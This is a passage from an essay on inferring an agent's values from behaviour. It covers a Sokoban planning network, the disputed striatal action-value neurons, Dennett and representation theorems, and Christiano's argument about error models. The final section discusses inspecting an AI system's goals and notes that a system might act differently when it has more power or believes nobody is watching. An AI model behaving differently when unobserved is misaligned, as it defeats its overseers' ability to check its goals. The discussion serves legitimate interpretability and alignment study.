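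2. At each update, its weights copy these marks to neighbouring squares, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Copying straight on is stronger than copying around a corner, so routes turn mainly when they have to.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The same weights copy these back along the route, which weakens it and lets another route grow.
4. Where two routes compete for the same box, the channels for different directions suppress each other until one wins.

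In one large level, a route ran up to a wall, turned right and hit a second wall. Negative numbers then spread back from the dead end, and the network found the correct route. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the numbers at the dead end to be positive, the network planned a path through the wall. Another level had two equally good routes, and removing the connections by which "down" and "right" suppress each other left both routes active.

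This partly matches a textbook search, which needs a representation of states, a model of what each action leads to, a rule for what to explore next and a value function for choosing among the results. Taufeeque and colleagues find something that corresponds to each. For example, the copying weights encode how a push changes a box's position, and the growth of a route from both ends resembles bidirectional search. But the network uses the same numbers to represent a route and to determine whether it is chosen. It doesn't build a tree of complete board positions, score the positions at the ends and pass those scores back.

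### A preference for short routes that no number records

In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans* (ICLR 2026), Taufeeque and colleagues say that the network has "sort of a value function". Targets contribute positive numbers and obstacles negative ones, both spread along the route, and the network usually selects the strongest route. This resembles backup, but the numbers don't measure expected reward. The agent lost 0.1 points for every step in training, so a value function should score a long route lower than a short one, which the path channels don't do.

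The network still usually takes the shorter route. Routes grow by a few squares per update, so a short one tends to connect its box and target first, and it then suppresses the competing routes.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested this explanation with a box that had one route of 13 squares and another of 7. They started the network with all but two squares of each route already drawn in its memory. It chose the longer route, which arrived with higher activation. When they left three squares missing from the long route and two from the short one, it chose the short one. The choice depended on both how much of a route the network still had to draw and how strongly it drew it.

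The network doesn't add up the steps in complete routes and compare the totals, but an observer who assumed it did could still fit a penalty per step to its moves. The penalty would predict ordinary play well and agree with the reward that the designers used in training, which would look like excellent confirmation. But the fitted model would predict the wrong result for the first of these two tests. That test starts with a route half drawn, which doesn't normally happen, so an observer of ordinary games might never find the error.

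The network's failures on large levels could be misread in a similar way. It was trained on 10-by-10 grids, and on much larger ones its plans fade before they connect. It solves a zigzag level up to a size of 15 by 15 and fails beyond that. Someone who saw only its moves might infer that it discounts distant rewards heavily. But when Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that maintain and extend plans by 1.2, the same network solved zigzags up to 25 by 25. It had failed on the larger levels because its planning signal was too weak, not because it discounted distant rewards.

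Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser, a learned system that itself pursues a goal by internal optimisation, and that its value function differs harmlessly from the training reward. The evidence for planning is very good, and four more networks, trained separately, developed the same kinds of channels and weights. It is less clear whether the network has a value function, and the presentation's vaguer wording seems closer to the evidence. Taufeeque and colleagues also say that they could not label 21 channels, that they don't know what determines when the network switches between boxes, and that moving the agent by one square sometimes changes its plan for no apparent reason.

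### What a probe can miss

A probe can succeed by reading activations that the network doesn't use for the purpose being studied. Taufeeque and colleagues found that earlier probes for Sokoban plans relied partly on channels that were only correlated with the plan. Attempts to change the agent's next move succeeded 20.7% of the time when made through the probes for its own movement, and 53.2% of the time when made directly on the movement channels. For box movements the gap was small, with 82.5% success through the probes and 86.3% through the channels.

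The same problem would affect a search for the network's values. Besides choosing a move, the DRC network separately outputs an estimate of future reward. The training procedure uses this estimate, but the competition between routes does not depend on it. Taufeeque and colleagues think the network probably computes the estimate by counting the active squares in the path channels. A probe for expected reward would therefore very likely succeed, and so might one for the number of steps remaining. A researcher could then easily conclude, wrongly, that the network chooses routes by comparing these quantities.

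Probes also detect only what researchers think to look for. Bush and colleagues had to guess that the network would represent plans square by square. A preference that comes from how fast routes grow lies in the weights and the order of events, so it has no activation of its own for a probe to read. Researchers can find it by changing the network and observing the effect, as in the test with half-drawn routes.

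### Learning what to do without learning values

Neuroscientists have searched for values in the brain in much the same way. In a typical experiment, an animal chooses repeatedly between two actions that pay off with different probabilities, and the probabilities change from time to time. The standard model is Q-learning, in which the animal keeps an estimate $Q_i$ of the reward from each action $i$. After taking an action and receiving reward $R$, it updates that action's estimate:

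$$Q_i\leftarrow Q_i+\alpha\,(R-Q_i)$$

where $\alpha$ is now a learning rate. It then chooses Boltzmann-rationally between the two estimates. Researchers fit $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to the animal's choices and feed its actual rewards into the formula to get its supposed values on every trial.

An animal could learn the task without any such estimates. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, simulated a learner that stores a single number $W$ and takes action 1 with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-W})$. After each trial it changes $W$ by

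$$\Delta W=\alpha\,(2R-1)(a-p)$$

where $R$ is 1 for a reward and 0 otherwise, and $a$ is 1 if it took action 1 and 0 if it took action 2. Reward makes the action it has just taken more likely, and no reward makes it less likely. With $\alpha=0.17$ and no initial preference, one reward for action 1 raises its probability from 50% to 52.1%.

The simulated learner came to prefer the better action each time the probabilities changed. It never computed a value for either action, but Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein could still fit Q-learning to its choices and obtain a value for each action on every trial.

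The difference between the two learners is clearest when both actions are rewarded equally often. If both are rewarded 90% of the time, the fitted values end up near 0.9, and if both are rewarded 10% of the time, near 0.1. But $W$ changes on average by $2\alpha p(1-p)(p_1-p_2)$ per trial, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two actions' reward probabilities, so its average change is zero in both cases. The learner has a preference between the actions but no record of how good either is. The 0.9 comes from the observer's formula and the rewards the observer fed into it.

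A model that adjusts behaviour directly, without values, sometimes fits an animal's actions better than one that learns values. *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* (2023) describes mice that learned to collect a reward that followed a cue after a delay. A direct model fitted nine of them significantly better than a value-learning model with the same number of free parameters. This comparison used one model of each kind, so another value-learning model might do better. But the result shows that researchers can't assume an animal learns values just because it learns from reward.

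### The dispute over value neurons

Brain recordings might settle whether an animal has the values that a model assigns to it. Many studies have reported such values in the striatum, a deep brain region involved in learning and choosing actions. Researchers compared each neuron's firing, trial by trial, with the model's fitted values for the two actions, and counted the neuron as an action-value neuron if its firing was significantly correlated with exactly one of them. Between 12% and 40% of striatal neurons met this criterion, depending on the threshold.

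Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein applied the standard test to neurons that they knew had nothing to do with the values in question, and to simulated neurons that did follow a value:

| Neurons | Share that passed as action-value neurons |
|---|---|
| Simulated, following the value of one action | 42% |
| Simulated, with firing that drifts at random | 42% |
| Simulated, following the choice probability of the learner without values | 38% |
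| Recorded from a monkey's motor cortex in an unrelated experiment | 36% |
| Recorded from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats | 23% |

Chance should have produced about 10%. The drifting neurons passed because the test treats every trial as independent. Values change slowly as an animal learns, and firing rates also drift slowly. Two unrelated series like these often rise and fall together for a while, and recording for longer doesn't solve the problem.

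The neurons in the third row passed for another reason. The probability of taking action 1 rises with the first fitted value and falls with the second, so these neurons are correlated with both. Because the data are noisy, often only one of the two correlations reaches significance, and the test wrongly treats the other as absent.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein proposed a stricter test to guard against drift. A neuron passes only if its firing is more strongly related to the values from its own session than to values from other sessions. When they applied the test to earlier recordings from rats, the share of action-value neurons fell from 32% to 3.6%. It also misses more real cases, finding only 29% of the simulated neurons that followed a value, but that loss is much too small to explain the drop in the rats. They concluded that nobody had yet shown action values in the striatum, and made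 no claim about the rest of the brain.

In *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* (2021), Shin, Jang and colleagues replied with a new analysis of their earlier recordings from rats and monkeys. They used four tests that allow for slow drift, including the comparison between sessions, and checked with simulated neurons that none produced too many false positives. In rats, three of the tests found more action-value neurons than expected by chance in every area examined except one part of the striatum. The comparison between sessions found fewer, but still more than expected by chance in several areas, including other parts of the striatum. Shin and colleagues argue that this test is too strict for their data because all their sessions followed a similar pattern, which made the values from different sessions correlated.

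They also addressed the second problem. A neuron that tracks only the choice probability should respond to the difference between the two values but not to their sum. Depending on the area, between 26% and 63% of their action-value neurons responded to the sum. A learner that stores only $W$ has no quantity corresponding to this sum, so these neurons are evidence against the simplest account without values. However, the sum also rises when an animal has recently received many rewards, and a neuron could track recent rewards without helping to compare the actions. Neurons that responded to one action's value but to neither the sum nor the difference made up at most 23% of the action-value neurons in any area.

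The reply makes it hard to attribute all the reported signals to drift, but it is weaker evidence that animals choose by comparing action values. The values in the rat analysis came from a model fitted to behaviour, so the recordings aren't a fully independent check of that model. A neuron may also carry a value without affecting the choice, just as the Sokoban network's reward estimate doesn't affect the network's choices.

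Later studies have manipulated brain activity as well as recording it. *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* (2025) reports that stimulating dopamine neurons in mice was enough to create action-value signals in some striatal neurons. The values again came from a fitted Q-learning model. The experiment provides evidence about what produces these signals. To find out whether a mouse uses them to choose, researchers would have to alter the signal for one action and see whether the mouse's choice changed to match, as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban network's plans.

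## What a fitted evaluation function can be said to be

A researcher who alters a mouse's neural signals to see whether its choices change is assuming that values are something inside the mouse. On another view, an agent that reliably acts as if it had certain values does have them, whatever goes on inside it. A good enough fit to the agent's actions would then be all the evidence an observer needs to attribute those values to it.

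### Acting as if

The economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known argument for theories of this kind. An expert billiard player makes shots as if working out the angles from mathematical formulas. Nobody thinks the player does these calculations, but the formulas predict the shots well because a player who couldn't get roughly the same results wouldn't be an expert. Similarly, firms behave as if they calculated how to maximise profit, because those that stray too far from maximising it tend to go out of business. Friedman concluded that economists should judge a theory by its predictions, not by whether its assumptions are realistic.

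Economists who work with revealed preference similarly treat a preference as a ranking that accounts for someone's choices. Skalse and Abate note that inverse reinforcement learning roughly corresponds to this idea.

The argument is weaker for fitted evaluation functions than it looks. Friedman's example of a formula with an unrealistic assumption was the law of falling bodies, which ignores air resistance. The law works for a ball dropped from a roof but fails for a feather, and Friedman counted the conditions under which a formula works as part of the hypothesis. The one-step function in the L and R example works until a new rule removes the state worth 9, so an observer who follows Friedman has to state that the function works only while that state is available.

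The billiard player's skill also gives us a reason to expect the formulas to work. We have no such reason with a chess beginner, because beginners can play badly in many different ways, and their results don't push them towards the moves that any particular evaluation function would recommend.

Dekel and Lipman (2010) argue in *How (Not) to Do Decision Theory* that the goal of economic theory, too, is to provide both predictions and understanding.

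### Dennett's real patterns

In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett defends a more careful version of the as-if view, about beliefs and desires in general. He describes the "intentional stance", a strategy for predicting what something will do. The observer treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. In chess this rarely identifies the opponent's exact move, but it narrows the legal moves to perhaps half a dozen serious candidates. On Dennett's account, anything whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts is a believer, and its real beliefs are those the most predictive interpretation attributes to it.

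An obvious objection is that the strategy also works on a lectern. We can explain why the lectern stays put by supposing that it wants to be at the centre of the civilised world and believes it is already there. Dennett replies that this interpretation gives us no new predictive power, because we already knew what the lectern would do and chose the beliefs and desires to match. The same reply rules out Mindermann and Armstrong's reward function that gives a man 1 point for whatever he actually does.

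Critics called Dennett an instrumentalist, meaning someone who treats beliefs and desires as useful fictions, and he had used the word himself. Stich reports in *Connectionism, Realism, and realism* that Dennett came to regard using it as "a tactical error" and said he had always been a sort of realist.

Dennett holds that an observer is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but whether it then works is an objective fact. He imagines Martians who can predict a stockbroker's every finger movement from physics alone. They would still miss something real if they didn't notice that countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market.

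Successful prediction also limits what can be inside the agent. We might call one state of a simple thermostat a belief that the room is cold, but the same device could regulate the water in a tank if it were connected to different equipment. If we gave it eyes, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy its own fuel, its internal states would have to fit together in so many ways that they could hardly be about anything except heating this room.

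Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, offers a more exact test. Data contain a real pattern if they can be described more briefly than by listing every item. In the L and R example, listing 1,000 choices takes 1,000 bits. An efficient code based on the one-step model, which predicts L 88% of the time, needs about 527 bits, plus a few to state the model, so the fitted difference of +2 describes a real pattern. But that pattern holds only under the old rules. Once the state worth 9 is gone, the agent picks R 98% of the time, and the same code needs about 3,017 bits.

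Dennett also accepts that two conflicting patterns can be equally real. Suppose Brown and Jones interpret a woman called Ella differently and bet on what she will do. Each is sometimes wrong, and their successes follow no pattern that would help either of them improve. Dennett holds that no deeper fact then makes one of them right about what Ella really believes. The two-step model, however, predicts better than the one-step model whenever a change in the rules affects the second step. That is the kind of pattern missing from Brown and Jones's case, so the two functions aren't equally good rivals. By Dennett's standard of the most predictive interpretation, the one-step function isn't the agent's.

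That leaves cases where two accounts of an agent predict the same actions under all conditions. Engel (1995), in *Le patternalisme de Dennett*, objects that patterns are too weak and indeterminate a notion to support realism about the mind, and that Dennett avoids explaining exactly how the level of beliefs and desires relates to the physical level. The objection seems right for a computer program, because Shannon's chess program contains the 9 points for a queen, while a dictionary of moves that played identically would not.

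### Values as something inside the agent

Realists about values hold that a function can fit all of an agent's choices without being present in the agent. Their clearest argument comes from the debate about representation theorems in decision theory. Such a theorem shows that if someone's preferences meet certain conditions, such as never preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, then one set of probabilities and essentially one utility function represent that person as maximising expected utility. Realists argue that these need not be the person's real degrees of belief and desire.

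Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that being representable as something is different from being it. A bank machine, for example, can be represented as a human teller with a tireless work ethic. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes is struck on the head and acquires the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty, while his dispositions to act stay the same. The theorem still yields Holmes's old utilities, which no longer describe his mind. Desires and actions may be too closely linked for this to happen, but that is an extra assumption about psychology, which the theorem doesn't supply. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, agrees that the theorems don't show that the constructed probabilities match a person's degrees of belief.

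The utility function is unique only if the person really combines beliefs and desires by the expected-utility rule. The philosopher Lyle Zynda pointed out that the same preferences fit other combinations of beliefs and rule. For example, an agent's confidence might run from 1 to 10 instead of from 0 to 1, so that $b=9p+1$. If the agent subtracts 1 from each degree of confidence before weighting the utilities, then

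$$\sum_i (b_i-1)\,u_i = 9\sum_i p_i\,u_i$$

and it ranks every option just as an expected-utility maximiser would.

This alternative looks like a change of units. Donald Davidson, another philosopher Dennett discusses, compared rival interpretations of a person to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperatures. But the comparison doesn't apply to the L and R example, where the one-step observer ranks the two states in the opposite order from the agent. Changing units doesn't reverse an order, so the fitted function can't be the agent's own function on a different scale.

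Someone who wants to keep the theorem's utilities can instead define "utility" as whatever function represents the choices. Meacham and Weisberg accept that anyone may define a word this way, but the definition gives no reason to think the result has anything to do with desire. Many people will drive across town to pay $40 for groceries instead of $50, but not to pay $2,285 for a computer instead of $2,295. A utility function could represent both choices, perhaps by including a special pleasure in large percentage discounts. But if every habit, impulse and bias is built into the function this way, nobody can ever fail to pursue what they want, and the function is just a record of what they do. A fitted evaluation function that includes the effects of the agent's search has the same defect.

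Meacham and Weisberg write about beliefs and utilities, but their distinction between representing and being applies directly to fitted evaluation functions. It also applies for people who doubt that utilities are real things in the head. Meacham and Weisberg point out that anti-realists still expect to use evidence to decide which theoretical quantities are worth using.

The realist view has a difficulty of its own, which is that an agent can contain several things with a claim to be its values. de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, treats values as psychological facts and gives the example of Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. An observer might infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding, when she values it only as a way to avoid flu. De Font-Reaulx calculates the value of such a means from the difference it makes to the end. If flu is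 worth −100 to Miriam and the vaccine cuts her risk from 20% to 5%, being vaccinated is worth

$$(-100\times0.05)-(-100\times0.20)=15$$

The 15 and the −100 are both facts about Miriam's psychology. If she learned that she was immune, the 15 would fall to zero but the −100 would stay. An observer who had fitted 15 points to being vaccinated would keep sending her to the clinic.

### Letting the use decide

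Much of the disagreement is easier to handle if we first ask what someone wants the function for. Skalse and Abate need to define, for their theorems, when an inferred reward function is close enough to the true one. They suggest that someone who will use it only to compute one particular thing can treat two reward functions as equivalent if both give the same result for that thing. In the L and R game, +2 is as good as the true value for predicting choices under the original rules, but not after the rules change.

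This approach doesn't answer the realist's question, because whether the agent scores *l* below *r* is a fact about the agent that doesn't depend on how anyone plans to use the answer. The intended use does determine how serious a mistake about that fact would be. The danger is that people fit a function for one use and then adopt it for a more demanding one, where the original tests no longer cover the mistakes that matter.

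### Predicting what the agent will do

Prediction under familiar conditions has the weakest requirement, which is that the model's choice probabilities match the agent's in the situations that will come up. A wrong planner does no harm if they match. The main risk is that errors in different situations cancel out in the average. The simplest model of the coin collector, for example, got the average right but both kinds of choice wrong. An observer can detect such errors by comparing predicted and actual choice rates separately for each kind of situation, using choices left out of the fit.

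Prediction becomes harder when the environment or the agent's thinking time changes, because any part of the search that the observer has mistaken for evaluation stays fixed in the fitted function when it should change. The observer can test for this mistake by writing down a prediction and then deliberately making such a change. The test can be very quick. After the state worth 9 disappears from the L and R game, each choice of R favours the two-step model by a factor of about eight, so two such choices favour it by 68 to 1.

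A similar check on human players could build on the experiment in which van Opheusden and colleagues varied the time per move. They refitted the whole model at each time limit. A stricter test would keep the weights from the 5-second fit, let only the search depth change, and measure how well the model predicted moves at 20 seconds. This model might well do worse than a refitted one, since the fitted rate of oversights also rose with more time. The size of the gap would show how much of the change search depth alone can explain.

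### Choosing on the agent's behalf

Someone may instead want a program to optimise the fitted function and make better choices for the agent than the agent would. An error that hardly affects prediction can then become serious. For example, Paulsen and Fürnkranz's chess functions give the queen a low value. If the players merely overlooked threats to their queens, that value may help to predict how often they lose them. But a program that maximised the same function would give up its queen for a rook and a bishop whenever it could.

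The important distinction here is between what the agent does by mistake and what it does because it wants to. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues that telling these apart is the central difficulty in inferring people's goals, and that more data won't remove it. In his "easy" version of the problem, the observer has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and only has to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considers even this problem wide open.

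Christiano argues that although a more accurate model is usually better, a perfectly accurate model of a person's choices, used to make choices, would reproduce the person's mistakes. To do better, a helper needs a model of those mistakes to determine which parts of the person's behaviour to keep and which to discard. He therefore calls the error model "the main affair". Data on behaviour can't train it in the usual way, because predictive accuracy doesn't separate the good part of a decision from the bad part. He also doubts that writing it by hand would be easier than writing a complete model of human behaviour, since human decisions come from a tangle of processes shaped by evolution. A principled answer to what the brain is optimising would most likely be something like reproductive success, which is not what people mean when they ask for help.

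Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem supports the claim about data, because every planner-reward pair they consider fits the whole table equally well.

Christiano accepts that a simple error model can be good enough for driving from one place to another, though probably not for designing a city or running a company. Chess belongs with the easier tasks. With a deep search, even the program using the function fitted to beginners played far better than the beginners did. But the rules of chess already determine who has won, so nobody had to infer the goal from the players' moves.

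**Simple goals, competently pursued.** *Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022) proposes to separate goals from mistakes by preferring utility functions that are simple and that the person pursues well. It measures how well by asking how rarely a random policy would do better. In its simplest form, the weight on a utility function $U$ is

$$w(U)\;\propto\;\frac{2^{-K(U)}}{\Pr(\text{a random policy does at least as well by } U)}$$

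where $K(U)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for $U$. The hope is that irrational behaviour will lower the person's measured competence instead of making the inferred goal more complicated.

A small calculation suggests that this depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose a person makes 100 yes-or-no choices and gets 90 right, and random policies toss a coin for each choice. A random policy does at least as well about once in $2^{56}$ attempts, so the true goal gains 56 bits. A rival goal that treats the ten mistakes as things the person wanted makes all 100 choices correct and gains 100 bits, but specifying which ten choices are exceptions takes about 44 bits, so the two goals tie. If the mistakes follow a rule, such as ignoring any prize more than two steps away, describing the exceptions might take only 15 extra bits. The false goal would then score 29 bits higher than the true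 one, and a short search would be misclassified as a preference.

The proposal allows other trade-offs between simplicity and competence, and it allows giving less credit to a goal that makes a person look too close to perfect. Either change could correct the result. But choosing how much imperfection to expect amounts to choosing an error model, which Christiano thought the observer would need. *Finding Goals in the World Model* also acknowledges that people may be so bad at pursuing the goals they would endorse that the method would select a different goal, though it treats this as less likely.

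An observer can learn what mistakes people make by studying them on tasks with known rewards, as Shah and colleagues did with simulated agents in 2019. The findings apply to tasks with unknown rewards provided people make the same kinds of mistake there.

De Font-Reaulx points out that we can be confident a stranger doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, even if we have never seen the stranger near one, because we know the stranger cares about health. An observer who models how values depend on one another can therefore infer what someone values in situations where their behaviour hasn't been observed. This is useful, but it doesn't identify mistakes. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what a helper should do for someone who smokes only because they falsely believe smoking is nearly harmless.

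A reader of Christiano's post suggested that where a person's preference is unclear, a helper could protect the person's ability to choose instead of maximising a guess at it. This is sensible and makes a wrong error model less harmful, but it gives up some of the benefit that made people want a helper smarter than themselves.

All of these replies still need an error model, although the first and third show that it need not be a complete theory of human psychology. A practical check is to look only at the cases where the optimiser's choice differs from the agent's, since those depend on the error model. The optimiser can show the agent the consequences of each option and ask which is better. A chess player who had simply overlooked threats would object to losing the queen for a rook and a bishop. The check relies on the agent understanding the consequences, so it works better for a chess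 position than for a city plan.

### Reading the function as an AI system's goal

The requirements on a fitted function are strictest when an inspector wants to know what an AI system is after. The function must correspond to something the system computes and acts on, and that must be what the system pursues, not a stand-in like the 9 points for a queen. Some learners have no values to find, like the simulated learner that stored a single preference. Others behave as if they weighed a quantity they never calculate, as the Sokoban network did with route length.

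More records of ordinary behaviour won't expose this mismatch. The inspector can instead find the internal quantity that is supposed to be the evaluation, raise it for an option the system would normally reject, and see whether the system then chooses that option. If it doesn't, either the inspector has changed the wrong quantity or the fitted function describes the choices without describing their cause. If it does, the inspector still has to find out whether the quantity is an end or a means, as with Miriam's vaccination. Offering the system a more direct way to get what the quantity seems to stand for would help tell which it is.

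An inspector who accepts Dennett's view, on which a system's goal is whatever best predicts its behaviour across all conditions, has almost as much reason to look inside the system as one who thinks a goal is something in the machine. No inspector can try all conditions, and the important ones may be those in which the system has much more power than it had during testing, or has good evidence that nobody is watching. A function that matches the system's internal workings is more likely to keep predicting correctly in those conditions than one that merely fits its past actions.
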